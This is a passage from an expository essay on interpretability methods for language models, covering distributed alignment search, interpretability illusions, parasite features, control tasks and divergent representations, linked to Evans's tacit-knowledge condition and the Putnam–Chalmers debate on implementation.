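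Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and swapped half of the coordinates in the middle layer. Only the two larger models learn the task, but reversible networks reached a perfect IIA on all four when their weights were still random. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smaller models after full training, though less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of small models bunch together late in training, which would make the information harder to extract with the map.

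The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer reversible network had a nearly perfect IIA from the start of training. Simpler reversible networks reached this level later, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. The search for a map can also fail where the theorem leads us to expect success. In one of five further training runs, the model learned the task but no map reached a high IIA, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to poor training of the map.

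### The non-linear representation dilemma

These results create what Sutter and colleagues call the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If an experimenter allows only rotations, she assumes that networks encode variables linearly, and she may miss a variable that a network uses. If she allows any map, every algorithm passes the test. She could allow maps of intermediate complexity, but nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map can be. Researchers had the same dispute about probes a few years earlier and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps if there is reason to believe that the network encodes the variable linearly.

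The first option is worse the more often networks encode variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. But a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can give that plane two coordinates of its own, so DAS may still work in this case. Jennifer White and colleagues found in 2021 that non-linear probes recover syntactic structure from language models better than linear ones. But probe results are only weak evidence that a rotation would miss the grammar that guides the model. Rotations also produce some false positives.

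Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because building it takes complete knowledge of the hidden states and of how the rest of the network responds to them. They note that the theorem does not imply that a search could learn such a map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs. The maps they learned did work on new sentences, but the names in those sentences had also occurred in training. With names absent from training, they found no alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the reversible network still reached a perfect IIA and the rotation a fairly high one.

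Testing on new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not. This is encouraging, but Sutter and colleagues tried only one algorithm on these models. We don't know whether such testing would also distinguish two equivalent algorithms in a trained model, as a test of grammar must.

### Quine's indeterminacy again

A network that solves the task is like Quine's native speakers, whose behaviour fits several equivalent grammars. Interventions can reveal differences between two networks that behave alike, but they can't settle which grammar a network uses if we can freely choose which altered state counts as which swap, because we can then choose a map that fits whatever differences they reveal. Saying that a network implements an algorithm under some map or other then means little more than that the two give the same outputs, which is true of all the equivalent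 algorithms that fit into the network's layers.

The map in the proof can easily be changed so that all singular prompts share a value, as Evans's common-cause condition seems to require. In the example they share none, because the first coordinate is 1 for "Today the key" and 3 for "Yesterday the key". If the first coordinate is instead 0 for singular and 1 for plural, and the spare coordinate is left alone, the four states become (0, 1), (1, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 4). Putting the number of "Today the keys" into "Yesterday the key" now gives (1, 3), which no prompt produces, so we can again choose a hidden state that leads to *were*. Changing the shared value then changes the verb, although the network may simply have memorised four answers.

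### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988, when he argued that an ordinary rock implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it. Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, radiation from the rock's surroundings keeps changing it, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam divides this period into seven one-minute stages and defines A as any state from stages 1, 3, 5 or 7, and B as any state from stages 2, 4 or 6. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. Like the proof of Sutter and colleagues,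 it starts from states that never repeat and groups them to suit the algorithm.

Chalmers replied that the rock only happened to go through this sequence. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move to state B whenever it is in state A, however it got there. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have ended up in some other state. The rock would also need counterparts for the automaton's other transitions, including those that did not occur in these seven minutes.

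In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answered Chalmers by defending the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one run. A single trace is not enough to answer Evans's question, which is about what one state would contribute to many different sentences.

Chalmers also saw that his requirement is easier to meet than it looks. A system that contains a reliable clock, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, implements every automaton without inputs. For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam had made the narrower claim that any system with the right outputs for its inputs implements the automaton. Chalmers showed that this too is nearly right, even if the transitions must also hold in cases that don't occur. The system only needs a dial and a memory that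 records every input. For example, a machine that always outputs 0 and has such a dial and memory implements a machine that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

A network that loses no information has a memory of this kind, because its hidden state identifies the whole input. So by Chalmers's own argument, his demand for counterfactuals cannot rule out the rival algorithms. Interchange interventions test counterfactuals, and the map in the proof passes every such test. It is no accident that the network would give *were* if its hidden state were the one we labelled (2, 3), but that state counts as a plural subject with *yesterday* only because we gave it that label.

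Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show that any invertible redescription of a system preserves its counterfactuals in this way. Their example is a simplified version of hierarchical equality. One circuit computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step and copies it to the output. It also computes whether the first pair matches, but doesn't use the result. We can redescribe the circuit with a new variable for whether the final answer and the first-pair result agree, which they do exactly when the second pair matches. In the new description, the circuit checks each pair and compares the results.

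To set the redescription's new variable to "the second pair matches", we have to make the answer copy the result for the first pair. The original circuit has no connection between the two, so the intervention has to add one. The new description's counterfactuals are true, but they describe the rewired circuit.

Chalmers's own solution was to propose *combinatorial-state automata*, whose states have several components, and to require that each component correspond to a distinct region of the physical system. This requirement excludes the map in the proof, because each of the map's coordinates depends on all the units. Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. The requirement is also too strict for neural networks, because it would exclude the rotation that separated person from number in the network that adds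 *-s* to verbs. A useful restriction on alignment maps has to allow that rotation but prevent us from choosing twelve of the sixteen verbs ourselves.

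## Linear alignment maps and the false positives they allow

The original form of DAS allows only rotations, so it cannot construct the arbitrary labels that let a more flexible map fit any algorithm to any network. This restriction makes sense if networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, a claim called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Good evidence supports the hypothesis for many features, but rotations and other linear maps can still make a network appear to follow a rule that it doesn't use.

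### The linear representation hypothesis

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version of the hypothesis. If a hidden state *h* encodes the concepts C₁ to Cₙ, then each concept has its own list of numbers, emb(C), and *h* is the sum of these lists:

*h* = emb(C₁) + emb(C₂) + … + emb(Cₙ)

For *keys*, one list might stand for the noun *key* and another for plural. To make the subject singular, we would subtract the list for plural and add the list for singular, and the same change would work for *students*. If grammatical categories worked like this, all plural subjects would share a feature that the later layers could use to choose the verb form.

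Some evidence suggests that language models represent certain concepts as directions in their hidden states. In *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), the difference between a model's representations of *men* and *women* is close to the difference between those of *king* and *queen*, as if a single direction stood for gender. Simple probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, can also often recover a concept, such as whether the model is about to write French.

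*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all are. A successful rotation requires only the weak version. The failure of every rotation counts against the algorithm only if the strong version is true, because otherwise the network might compute the variable but store it in some other way. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), it is doubtful that the hypothesis as usually stated is falsifiable, and such a claim is well defined only for a particular model, location, feature definition and test set.

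The strong version has counterexamples. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, learn to store sequences non-linearly. Aaron Mueller and colleagues found no rotation that aligned Llama 3.1 8B with a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, although the model gets over 99% of such sums right. The model might store the carry non-linearly or add without computing one. After results like this, experimenters are tempted to try a more flexible map.

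The next step up from a rotation is any invertible linear map, which may also stretch and skew the hidden states. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same, and allowing stretches is a choice of this kind. It also changes what a swap does. Let *v* be the direction, of length 1, that a rotation turns into the first coordinate. Swapping that coordinate gives the hidden state

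*h*′ = *h*(base) + [(*h*(source) − *h*(base)) · *v*] *v*

The number in square brackets is the difference between source and base along *v*, and the swap moves the base by that amount along *v*. After a general linear map, the swap gives

*h*′ = *h*(base) + [(*h*(source) − *h*(base)) · *r*] *w*

With a linear alignment map, an interchange intervention on one dimension measures the difference between source and base along one direction, *r*, and moves the base along another, *w*, subject only to *r* · *w* = 1. Rotations force *r* and *w* to be the same, which is a good reason to prefer them, but they do not rule out false positives.

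### An interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that copies its input, a single number *x*. Its three hidden units have activations *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 1 is *disconnected* because the output doesn't depend on it. Unit 2 is *dormant* because changing it would change the output, but it is 0 for every input. The input therefore reaches the output only through unit 3.

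The table shows two swaps with 1 as the base and 5 as the source. One copies unit 3. The other swaps along the direction that gives equal weight to units 1 and 2, which changes their sum from 1 to 5 and leaves their difference unchanged.

| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after swapping unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
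| Base after swapping along units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps give the output that the copying algorithm predicts for any base and source. In the second swap, the disconnected unit (unit 1) supplies the information about the source, and the dormant unit (unit 2) passes it to the output. Neither unit could do this alone, since unit 1 has no effect on the output and unit 2 has the same value for both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this result an *interpretability illusion* because the swap creates a pathway that the network does not normally use.

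They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task, where the right answer is whichever of two names occurs only once in the prompt. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. In layers 7 and 8, attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between words) record whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use that information to copy the other name.

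Each layer also contains a module that works on each word position separately. It computes 3,072 activations, multiplies them by a weight matrix to get 768 numbers, and adds these to the hidden state. At least 2,304 independent directions among the activations are therefore disconnected. The module in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to the task, but DAS found a direction in it that appeared to hold the position of the names. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, in log-odds, and how often it changed the answer. A reduction of 100% means the model on average no longer prefers either name.

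| What Makelov and colleagues swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the layer 8 module | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the module's activations | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the hidden state after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

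Every direction in the hidden state is connected to some later part of the model, so for the lower half of the table Makelov and colleagues removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect three of the name-copying heads. Without that part, the direction in the hidden state keeps most of its effect, but the direction in the module loses most of it. Overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain this, because the test sentences had new names, places and templates. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the module's weights with random ones.

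The illusion also helps explain why Hase and colleagues could edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues' weight edits have nearly the same effect as an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the effect almost vanished. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant direction, which weakens Budding's case that successful edits reveal a common causal factor.

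### Are inactive directions unfaithful?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Hidden states can vary with the input along directions that the later layers don't use, so a direction that faithfully represents a variable can have a disconnected part. They test unit 3 of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal, by removing its disconnected part. As a direction, unit 3 is (0, 0, 1). Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder, again from 5 into 1, gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects unit 3.

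This result depends on not rescaling the remainder to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this example rescaling removes it, because the swap then gives exactly 5. The rescaled test is still no better here, because it also accepts the illusory direction. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), so the remainder points along it whatever direction we start with. We therefore cannot use the copying network to tell whether the test separates faithful directions from illusory ones.

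Wu and colleagues make a better point, which is that the network can be described in another way. Let *p* be the sum of units 1 and 2, and *q* their difference. For every input *x*, *p* and *q* both equal *x*. Since unit 2 is half of *p* − *q*, the output is *p* − *q* + unit 3, or *x* − *x* + *x*. On this description, the network has three copies of its input, two of which cancel out, and swapping *p* replaces a real copy. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions of the network are equally good.

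Makelov and colleagues argue that the GPT-2 module probably does not contain two signals that cancel, because strong features that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common. They also argue that a direction like this should exist in nearly every such module between two parts of a network that communicate, and it is implausible that all these modules take part. The result with random weights is the most convincing, because a direction that exists regardless of the weights is not evidence of what the network learned.

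Wu and colleagues also doubt that DAS gave a false positive in GPT-2. An IIA of 4.2% is a failure by the usual standard, and they got about the same figure when they repeated the experiment. The other measure can fall by half without changing the answer, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, so a single part that halves the preference matters. In GPT-2, an experimenter using IIA would have rejected the direction in the module and accepted the one in the hidden state.

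Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for variables in the hidden state itself, because everything the network passes on at that word position goes through it. The false positives in the next experiments occur in the hidden state.

### How a linear map joins unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can find a variable that does not exist by combining two unrelated directions. A *discriminative direction* separates inputs that have some feature from inputs that lack it. Moving a hidden state along a *steering direction* changes the output predictably. A *parasite feature* is an apparent variable that uses a discriminative direction to move hidden states along a steering direction, although the two are causally unrelated when the network runs normally.

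Suppose someone proposes that the gender of an English subject determines the number of the verb, so that we say "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". Take a model that handles English agreement correctly, and add a unit that records the subject's gender but has no connections to anything later. Let *g* be this unit's activation, −1 for *man* and 1 for *woman*, and let *n* be the hidden state's position along a direction that determines the verb. The model writes a singular verb if *n* is below 0 and a plural one if it is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so *n* is −1 for both.

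We can now use an invertible linear map to describe each hidden state by *g* and *n* − *g* instead of *g* and *n*. The new coordinates are (−1, 0) for *man* and (1, −2) for *woman*. To give *man* the gender of *woman*, we copy the first coordinate and get (1, 0). Undoing the map gives *g* = 1 and *n* = 0 + 1 = 1, so the model writes *are*, as the nonsense rule predicts. To give *woman* the gender of *man*, we change (1, −2) to (−1, −2), which gives *n* = −3, and the model writes *is*. The unit for gender still has no connections to anything later, but changing *g* while holding *n* − *g* fixed also changes *n*.

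A rotation is less able to do this. If we swap along the direction midway between *g* and *n*, *man* moves from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), exactly on the boundary between *is* and *are*. This is the furthest a swap along one direction can move *n*, since the shift is at most half the difference in *g*. A linear map can amplify that difference as much as necessary. But if *g* were −2 and 2, the rotation would also move *man* across the boundary.

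Sutter and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, some invertible linear map makes all the swaps of such a variable succeed:

1. *Steerability*: there is a steering direction with a threshold *S*, such that hidden states beyond +*S* give one output and those beyond −*S* give the other.
2. *Discrimination*: there is a discriminative direction with a threshold *D*, such that every input with the feature lies beyond +*D* and every input without it lies beyond −*D*.
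3. *Sufficient separation*: the two directions are not parallel, and the hidden states satisfy an inequality that leaves room for a suitable amplification.

To state the inequality, let *M* be the furthest that any hidden state lies from zero along the steering direction, *W* the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class, and *G* the smallest distance between any hidden state and a steering threshold. The swap multiplies the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction by some factor *k* and moves the base by that amount along the steering direction. When the two inputs belong to different classes, their difference is more than 2*D*, and the move must be long enough to cross the furthest threshold, so 2*Dk* has to be greater than *M* + *S*. When they belong to the same class, the move must not cross any threshold, so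 *Wk* has to be less than *G*. Some *k* does both if

(*M* + *S*) / 2*D* < *G* / *W*

The conditions require the two classes to be far apart and tightly grouped. Hidden states often cluster by features of the input, so Sutter and colleagues expect the conditions to hold for many pairs of directions. The theorem holds even if the network does not use the discriminative direction for the output in question. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, with the stricter requirement that *D* be greater than *M* + *S*, because a rotation cannot amplify.

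The theorem gives a perfect match only if the network already produces the algorithm's outputs without intervention. A swap between two inputs of the same class leaves the output unchanged. In the example above, the model still writes *is* after *woman* when we swap in the gender of another woman, but the nonsense rule predicts *are*, so it can't reach an IIA of 100%. This doesn't exclude a rule that gives the right answers but that the network doesn't use.

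### Gender, verbs and the carry digit

Sutter and colleagues tested the gender rule on Pythia-1b, a language model that handles both gender and number agreement well. They swapped part of the hidden state at the last token of the subject, using two different maps. With the first, they rotated the hidden state and swapped one coordinate, as in ordinary DAS. With the second, which they call *rotation+linear*, they rotated the hidden state, applied an invertible linear map to just the first two coordinates, and swapped one of those two. They trained both maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. Since the model does not follow the rule, they measured how far each swap shifted the log odds towards the predicted verb, with 0 meaning no shift.

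In Pythia-1b, the rotation+linear map had a strong effect across the layers, strongest in layer 4. The rotation alone had some effect but did not align the rule consistently. The more flexible map also did better at nearly every layer in Qwen2-1.5b, but it had no advantage in GPT2-medium. The table gives the shifts for some layers, including each map's best layer.

| Layer | GPT2-medium, rotation | GPT2-medium, rotation+linear | Qwen2-1.5b, rotation | Qwen2-1.5b, rotation+linear |
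|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.53 | 2.46 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| 11 | 1.56 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 2.83 |
| 14 | 2.31 | 1.08 | 1.80 | 2.55 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 1.66 | 2.06 |
| 23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 1.70 |

In GPT2-medium, a rotation produced a shift of 2.53 for a rule that no speaker of English follows, making the predicted kind of verb about twelve times as likely relative to the other kind. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether rotations find parasites in this model or whether the difference between the maps appears only in larger models. In either case, restricting the search to rotations does not guarantee that the rules it finds are real.

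The false positive for the gender rule is harmless because no linguist would propose that rule. The experiment on addition tests a rule that researchers had taken seriously. Under this rule, a model adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and adds 1 to the tens sum if the ones digits sum to more than 9. If we replace the carry value in "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with the one from "The sum of 18 and 11 is", which has no carry, a model that follows this rule should answer 81 instead of 91.

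Using Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues trained both maps on 34,400 pairs and tested them on 1,000 others. The rotation+linear map again succeeded where the rotation did not, and did best in layer 20. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model computes a carry after all, and that rotations were too rigid to find it.

But the same kind of map could make the carry value change the answer by 1, 2, or any other number up to 9, each with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No method of addition changes the answer by 7 when the ones digits carry. In another experiment, a map made the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, control whether Llama judged it positive or negative. Swapping the topic made the predicted judgement about 37 times as likely relative to the other, even though the nouns and adjectives in the test sentences had not occurred in training. Testing on new inputs therefore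 does not expose parasites, which generalise because both of the directions they combine are real, although it did separate the trained model from the untrained one in the experiments on arbitrary maps.

### How to recognise a parasite feature

The rotation+linear map changes only two coordinates before the swap, so Sutter and colleagues could plot them as a plane. They moved the hidden states of test-set prompts to points all over the plane and recorded how the output changed at each point. The plane had the same structure for both the gender rule and the carry. The prompts formed two separate groups along one diagonal, and the output changed along the perpendicular diagonal. Both groups lay in the region where the output stayed the same, so moving a prompt from one group to the other along their own diagonal doesn't change the output. The output changes only if we also move the prompt along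 the perpendicular diagonal, as the map does.

In the plane for ordinary number agreement in layer 2, where the shift in odds was 4.3, singular subjects were, by contrast, already in the region where the model writes a singular verb, and plural subjects were in the region where it writes a plural verb. The direction that separates the prompts can be the same as the one that changes the verb.

A right angle between the directions is not conclusive, because a later layer could read a feature from one direction and write its result to another. The stronger evidence is that moving a prompt along only the discriminative direction does not change the output, though this could still mislead if the network keeps a second copy of the feature elsewhere.

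Sutter and colleagues also tested whether Llama needs the plane for addition. It normally gets 99.1% of the sums right, and it still got 98.8% right when they removed the plane from the hidden state. Removing random planes gave an average of 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The loss is slightly larger than for a random plane, but tiny for a variable that is supposed to determine the tens digit. Networks sometimes compensate for damage, so Sutter and colleagues treat this as strong evidence rather than proof that the model does not use the plane. They leave open that Llama has a variable for the carry, perhaps stored non-linearly. The same test is impossible for the gender rule, since the model can't apply that rule to begin with.

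### Parasites and the common-cause condition

The gender swap shows that the hidden state can determine the verb, but it does not identify the cause of any verb the model normally writes, which is what Evans's condition concerns. When we change *man* to *woman* in an ordinary prompt, the hidden state moves along the gender direction, but the verb stays singular. Similarly, if a surgeon connected the part of a patient's brain that recognises gender to the part that chooses verbs, the patient might say "the woman are", but we would learn nothing about why the patient used to say "the woman is".

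As in the carry example, experimenters studying grammar normally test rules that give the right results, so ordinary sentences cannot reveal that the network doesn't use the rule. Any model that masters agreement must distinguish singular from plural subjects somewhere and be able to produce both singular and plural verbs. If two directions in the same hidden state meet the conditions of the theorem, a linear map will find a variable for number there, even if the network chooses its verbs in some other way. A rival grammar could pass in the same way if the hidden states separated its categories and some steering direction produced the outputs it predicts.

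A parasite's discriminative direction need not be disconnected, so one cannot defend the parasite by replying to Makelov and colleagues that natural activations often vary along disconnected directions. Pythia-1b, for example, can use gender to choose between *he* and *she* without using it to choose a verb. The steering direction need not be dormant either, so a swap may produce a hidden state quite like those the model normally has. The feature is a parasite because the two directions are causally independent in normal operation. Sutter and colleagues admit that they have no full definition of independence, but they think it is usually enough that the directions represent features that are unrelated in the language, as gender and verb number are, or that moving along one leaves the effect of the other unchanged.

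For a rule of grammar that gives the right results, the first condition seldom helps, because the features the rule connects are related in the language. The experimenter has to find out whether the network connects them, and has to do the same to apply Evans's condition. The evidence from the plane suggests that the network does connect them in ordinary number agreement. Even without the map, the difference between singular and plural subjects moves the hidden state along a direction that changes the verb. That direction is therefore a plausible common cause of the model's normal choices, at least for the tested sentences.

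## Other proposed limits on alignment maps

Restricting alignment maps to rotations excludes arbitrary maps but still admits dormant directions and parasite features, so researchers have looked for other ways to tell genuine alignments from false ones. In a test of tacit knowledge, a further limit on the maps should not only lower the scores but also have a reason in Evans's condition.

### Control tasks with arbitrary answers

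An experimenter who trains a map to fit one algorithm can run the same training on a meaningless target and compare the fit. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed this check for probes in 2019. They compared a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a *control task*, which requires memorising arbitrary labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the control, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the hidden states.

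*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) applied the idea to interventions. It has 29 tasks, all but one from an existing set of tests of English grammar. Each task has pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in one feature and therefore need different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" continues with *is* and "The authors near the senators" with *are*. The researchers used 400 examples to find a direction in the hidden state at each layer and several word positions. In 100 other examples, they replaced the hidden state's value along that direction with the value from the source sentence, and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the source's next word. They compared seven ways of finding the direction, including DAS and a linear probe.

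In the control version, the two answers are *dog* and *give*, so swapping singular for plural should change the answer from *dog* to *give*. A method's *selectivity* is its effect on the real task minus its effect on the control. The table gives averages over all tasks for four of the nine Pythia models tested.

| Model size (weights) | DAS, effect | DAS, selectivity | Probe, effect | Probe, selectivity |
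|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 2.93 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.34 | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 |

DAS has by far the largest effect in every model, but the probe is more selective in models with at least 160 million weights. Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's advantage to its training, which uses the model's outputs. DAS also found effects in a model with random weights.

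They then used DAS to study how Pythia-1b learns when *any* is allowed, as in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any". In the trained model, the information that the subject is negative passes from *no* to *that*, then *has*, then *landed*. The intermediate steps appeared one at a time, early in training. The probe and DAS mostly identified the same positions as important, so this result probably doesn't depend on DAS's flexibility.

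DAS succeeds on the control for much the same reason that parasite features succeed. Singular and plural subjects have different hidden states, some direction raises the probability of *give* relative to *dog*, and DAS can exploit both facts. But *dog* is an unlikely word after "The author near the senators", whereas *is* and *are* are both likely, so a false map may change the verb more easily. Subtracting the control's score can then leave some of the false effect. The later experiment in which a subject's gender determined the verb is a stricter control, because it keeps the likely answers and changes only the rule.

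For Evans's condition, the more important question is whether the sentences that a rule covers belong together. The control with *dog* and *give* cannot test this, since it keeps the division into singular and plural. A better control would divide the nouns at random and predict *is* for one group and *are* for the other. The sentence network would fail this control under an unrestricted map, because the map fits ten random sentences as well as the ten that contain *a*. An unrestricted map can also fit random groups to the word network, even though that network has a state for *a*. The control then shows that the map is too flexible, but not which network has the common cause.

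### Charging for complexity

Sutter and colleagues left open how complex a map may be. One could add the length of the map to the length of the theory and prefer the theory with the smaller total. T1 has 100 axioms, and its map to the sentence network needs 100 labels, one for each unit, for a total of 200 items. T2 has 21 axioms, and its map needs a table that gives a name and a predicate for each of the 100 units. If each table entry counts as one item, T2's total is 121, which is smaller than T1's. If the name and the predicate count separately, T2's total is 221, which is larger. But which theory the network implements should not depend on how we count table entries.

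How an alignment map grows with the language is a better test than its length. If Evans's language had 100 names and 100 predicates, the word network would need 200 labels and the sentence network 10,000. A map that needs a new entry for every sentence does what the common state was supposed to do, so Evans's condition does give a reason to reject it. A finite table could not cover a language with infinitely many sentences.

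A complexity penalty would do little to prevent the other false positives. The illusion in GPT-2 involved a single direction, and the map that found parasite features needed only four more numbers than a rotation. A heavy penalty could also lead us to reject a variable that the network uses but stores in a form that only a complex map can find.

A better argument for simple maps is that each part of a transformer layer begins by computing weighted sums of the hidden state, so the next layer can immediately use a variable that lies along a direction. The common-cause condition depends on how easily the rest of the network can use the variable, and the length of the experimenter's description is only a rough guide to that.

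### New words and sentences

Evans's learner, who has mastered *Fa*, *Ga* and *Fb* and then understands *Gb*, suggests testing an alignment on sentences that were not used to find it. Suppose we build a map from the first three sentences. In the word network, *Gb* activates the units for *G* and *b*, which the map already covers. In the sentence network, it activates a unit that none of the three sentences activated, and nothing in the network indicates which name goes with that unit. The experimenter must fix the map before choosing the test sentences, because someone who knows them can always add their units to the map.

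Geiger and colleagues give a philosophical reason for this test. They hold that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, and that what an internal state represents depends on which algorithm the system implements. Under loose standards for maps, a system would therefore have too many representations. They argue that questions about implementation and representation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

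Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask experimenters to state the conditions under which a result should carry over to new inputs. They point out that if the sentiment and the topic of a text always change together in the data, no method can separate them. Similarly, if every plural subject in the sample ends in *-s*, a variable for "ends in *-s*" will pass all the tests for plural. Adding more regular nouns won't separate the two variables, but adding irregular plurals such as *children* and *mice* will.

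This test works well against arbitrary maps, but not against the illusory direction in GPT-2 or the parasite features, which also worked on new words. It can also reject an alignment that is right for only part of a rule, for example if a network handles "the key and the lock" differently from other plural subjects. The failure then shows that the common cause covers fewer sentences than the rule does.

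### Keeping hidden states close to natural ones

An interchange intervention copies only values that some input produces, but it can combine them in a way that no input does. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that this is almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural hidden states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius *r*, with two states at (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) relative to its centre. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (*r*, *r*), which is about 1.4*r* from the centre and so outside the disc. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also found divergence from natural states in all three common methods they tested, including a version of DAS.

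Evans's condition seems to give a strong reason to care about this. A state that no sentence produces cannot explain how the speaker handles any sentence. Grant and colleagues show how such a state can mislead, using a small network that we can read as choosing a verb. The hidden state is four numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₄, and the next layer has three units:

- unit 1 = 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5
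- unit 2 = *h*₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄

Any negative result becomes 0. The network writes a plural verb if the units add up to more than 0. Plural subjects produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and singular subjects produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). To make a singular subject plural, we add the plural average minus the singular average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Verb |
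|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Plural |
| Plural, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Plural |
| Singular, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Singular |
| The same singular state after the addition, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Plural |

The intervention works, but only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues call this a *hidden pathway* and the divergence that triggers it *pernicious*. Divergence is *harmless* to a claim about the network's behaviour if the later layers ignore it. For example, if they use only the sign of the coordinate for number, its exact size doesn't matter. Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim, so a ban on all divergence would rule out many sound experiments. But Grant and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to identify the harmful cases.

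They instead propose penalizing each swap by the distance between the altered hidden state and the average of natural states that, according to the algorithm, have the right values. In a Llama-based model with seven billion weights, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In small synthetic tasks, maps trained with the penalty alone also worked better on classes unlike those they were trained on.

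However, an alignment can stay close to natural states without being genuine. When the arbitrary map swaps the name in the sentence network, it turns the state for *Fa* into exactly the state for *Fb*, so there is no divergence. In the gender parasite example, giving *man* the gender of *woman* produces the values we would expect for *women*. Both false positives would pass even a strict test for divergence.

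### Checking what happens downstream

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well distance from natural states detects hidden pathways. They planted such pathways in four language models, the largest with seven billion weights, so that they could switch the pathways off and see which interventions had depended on them. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary prompt in the experiment. The tasks included subject–verb agreement and choosing *he* or *she*.

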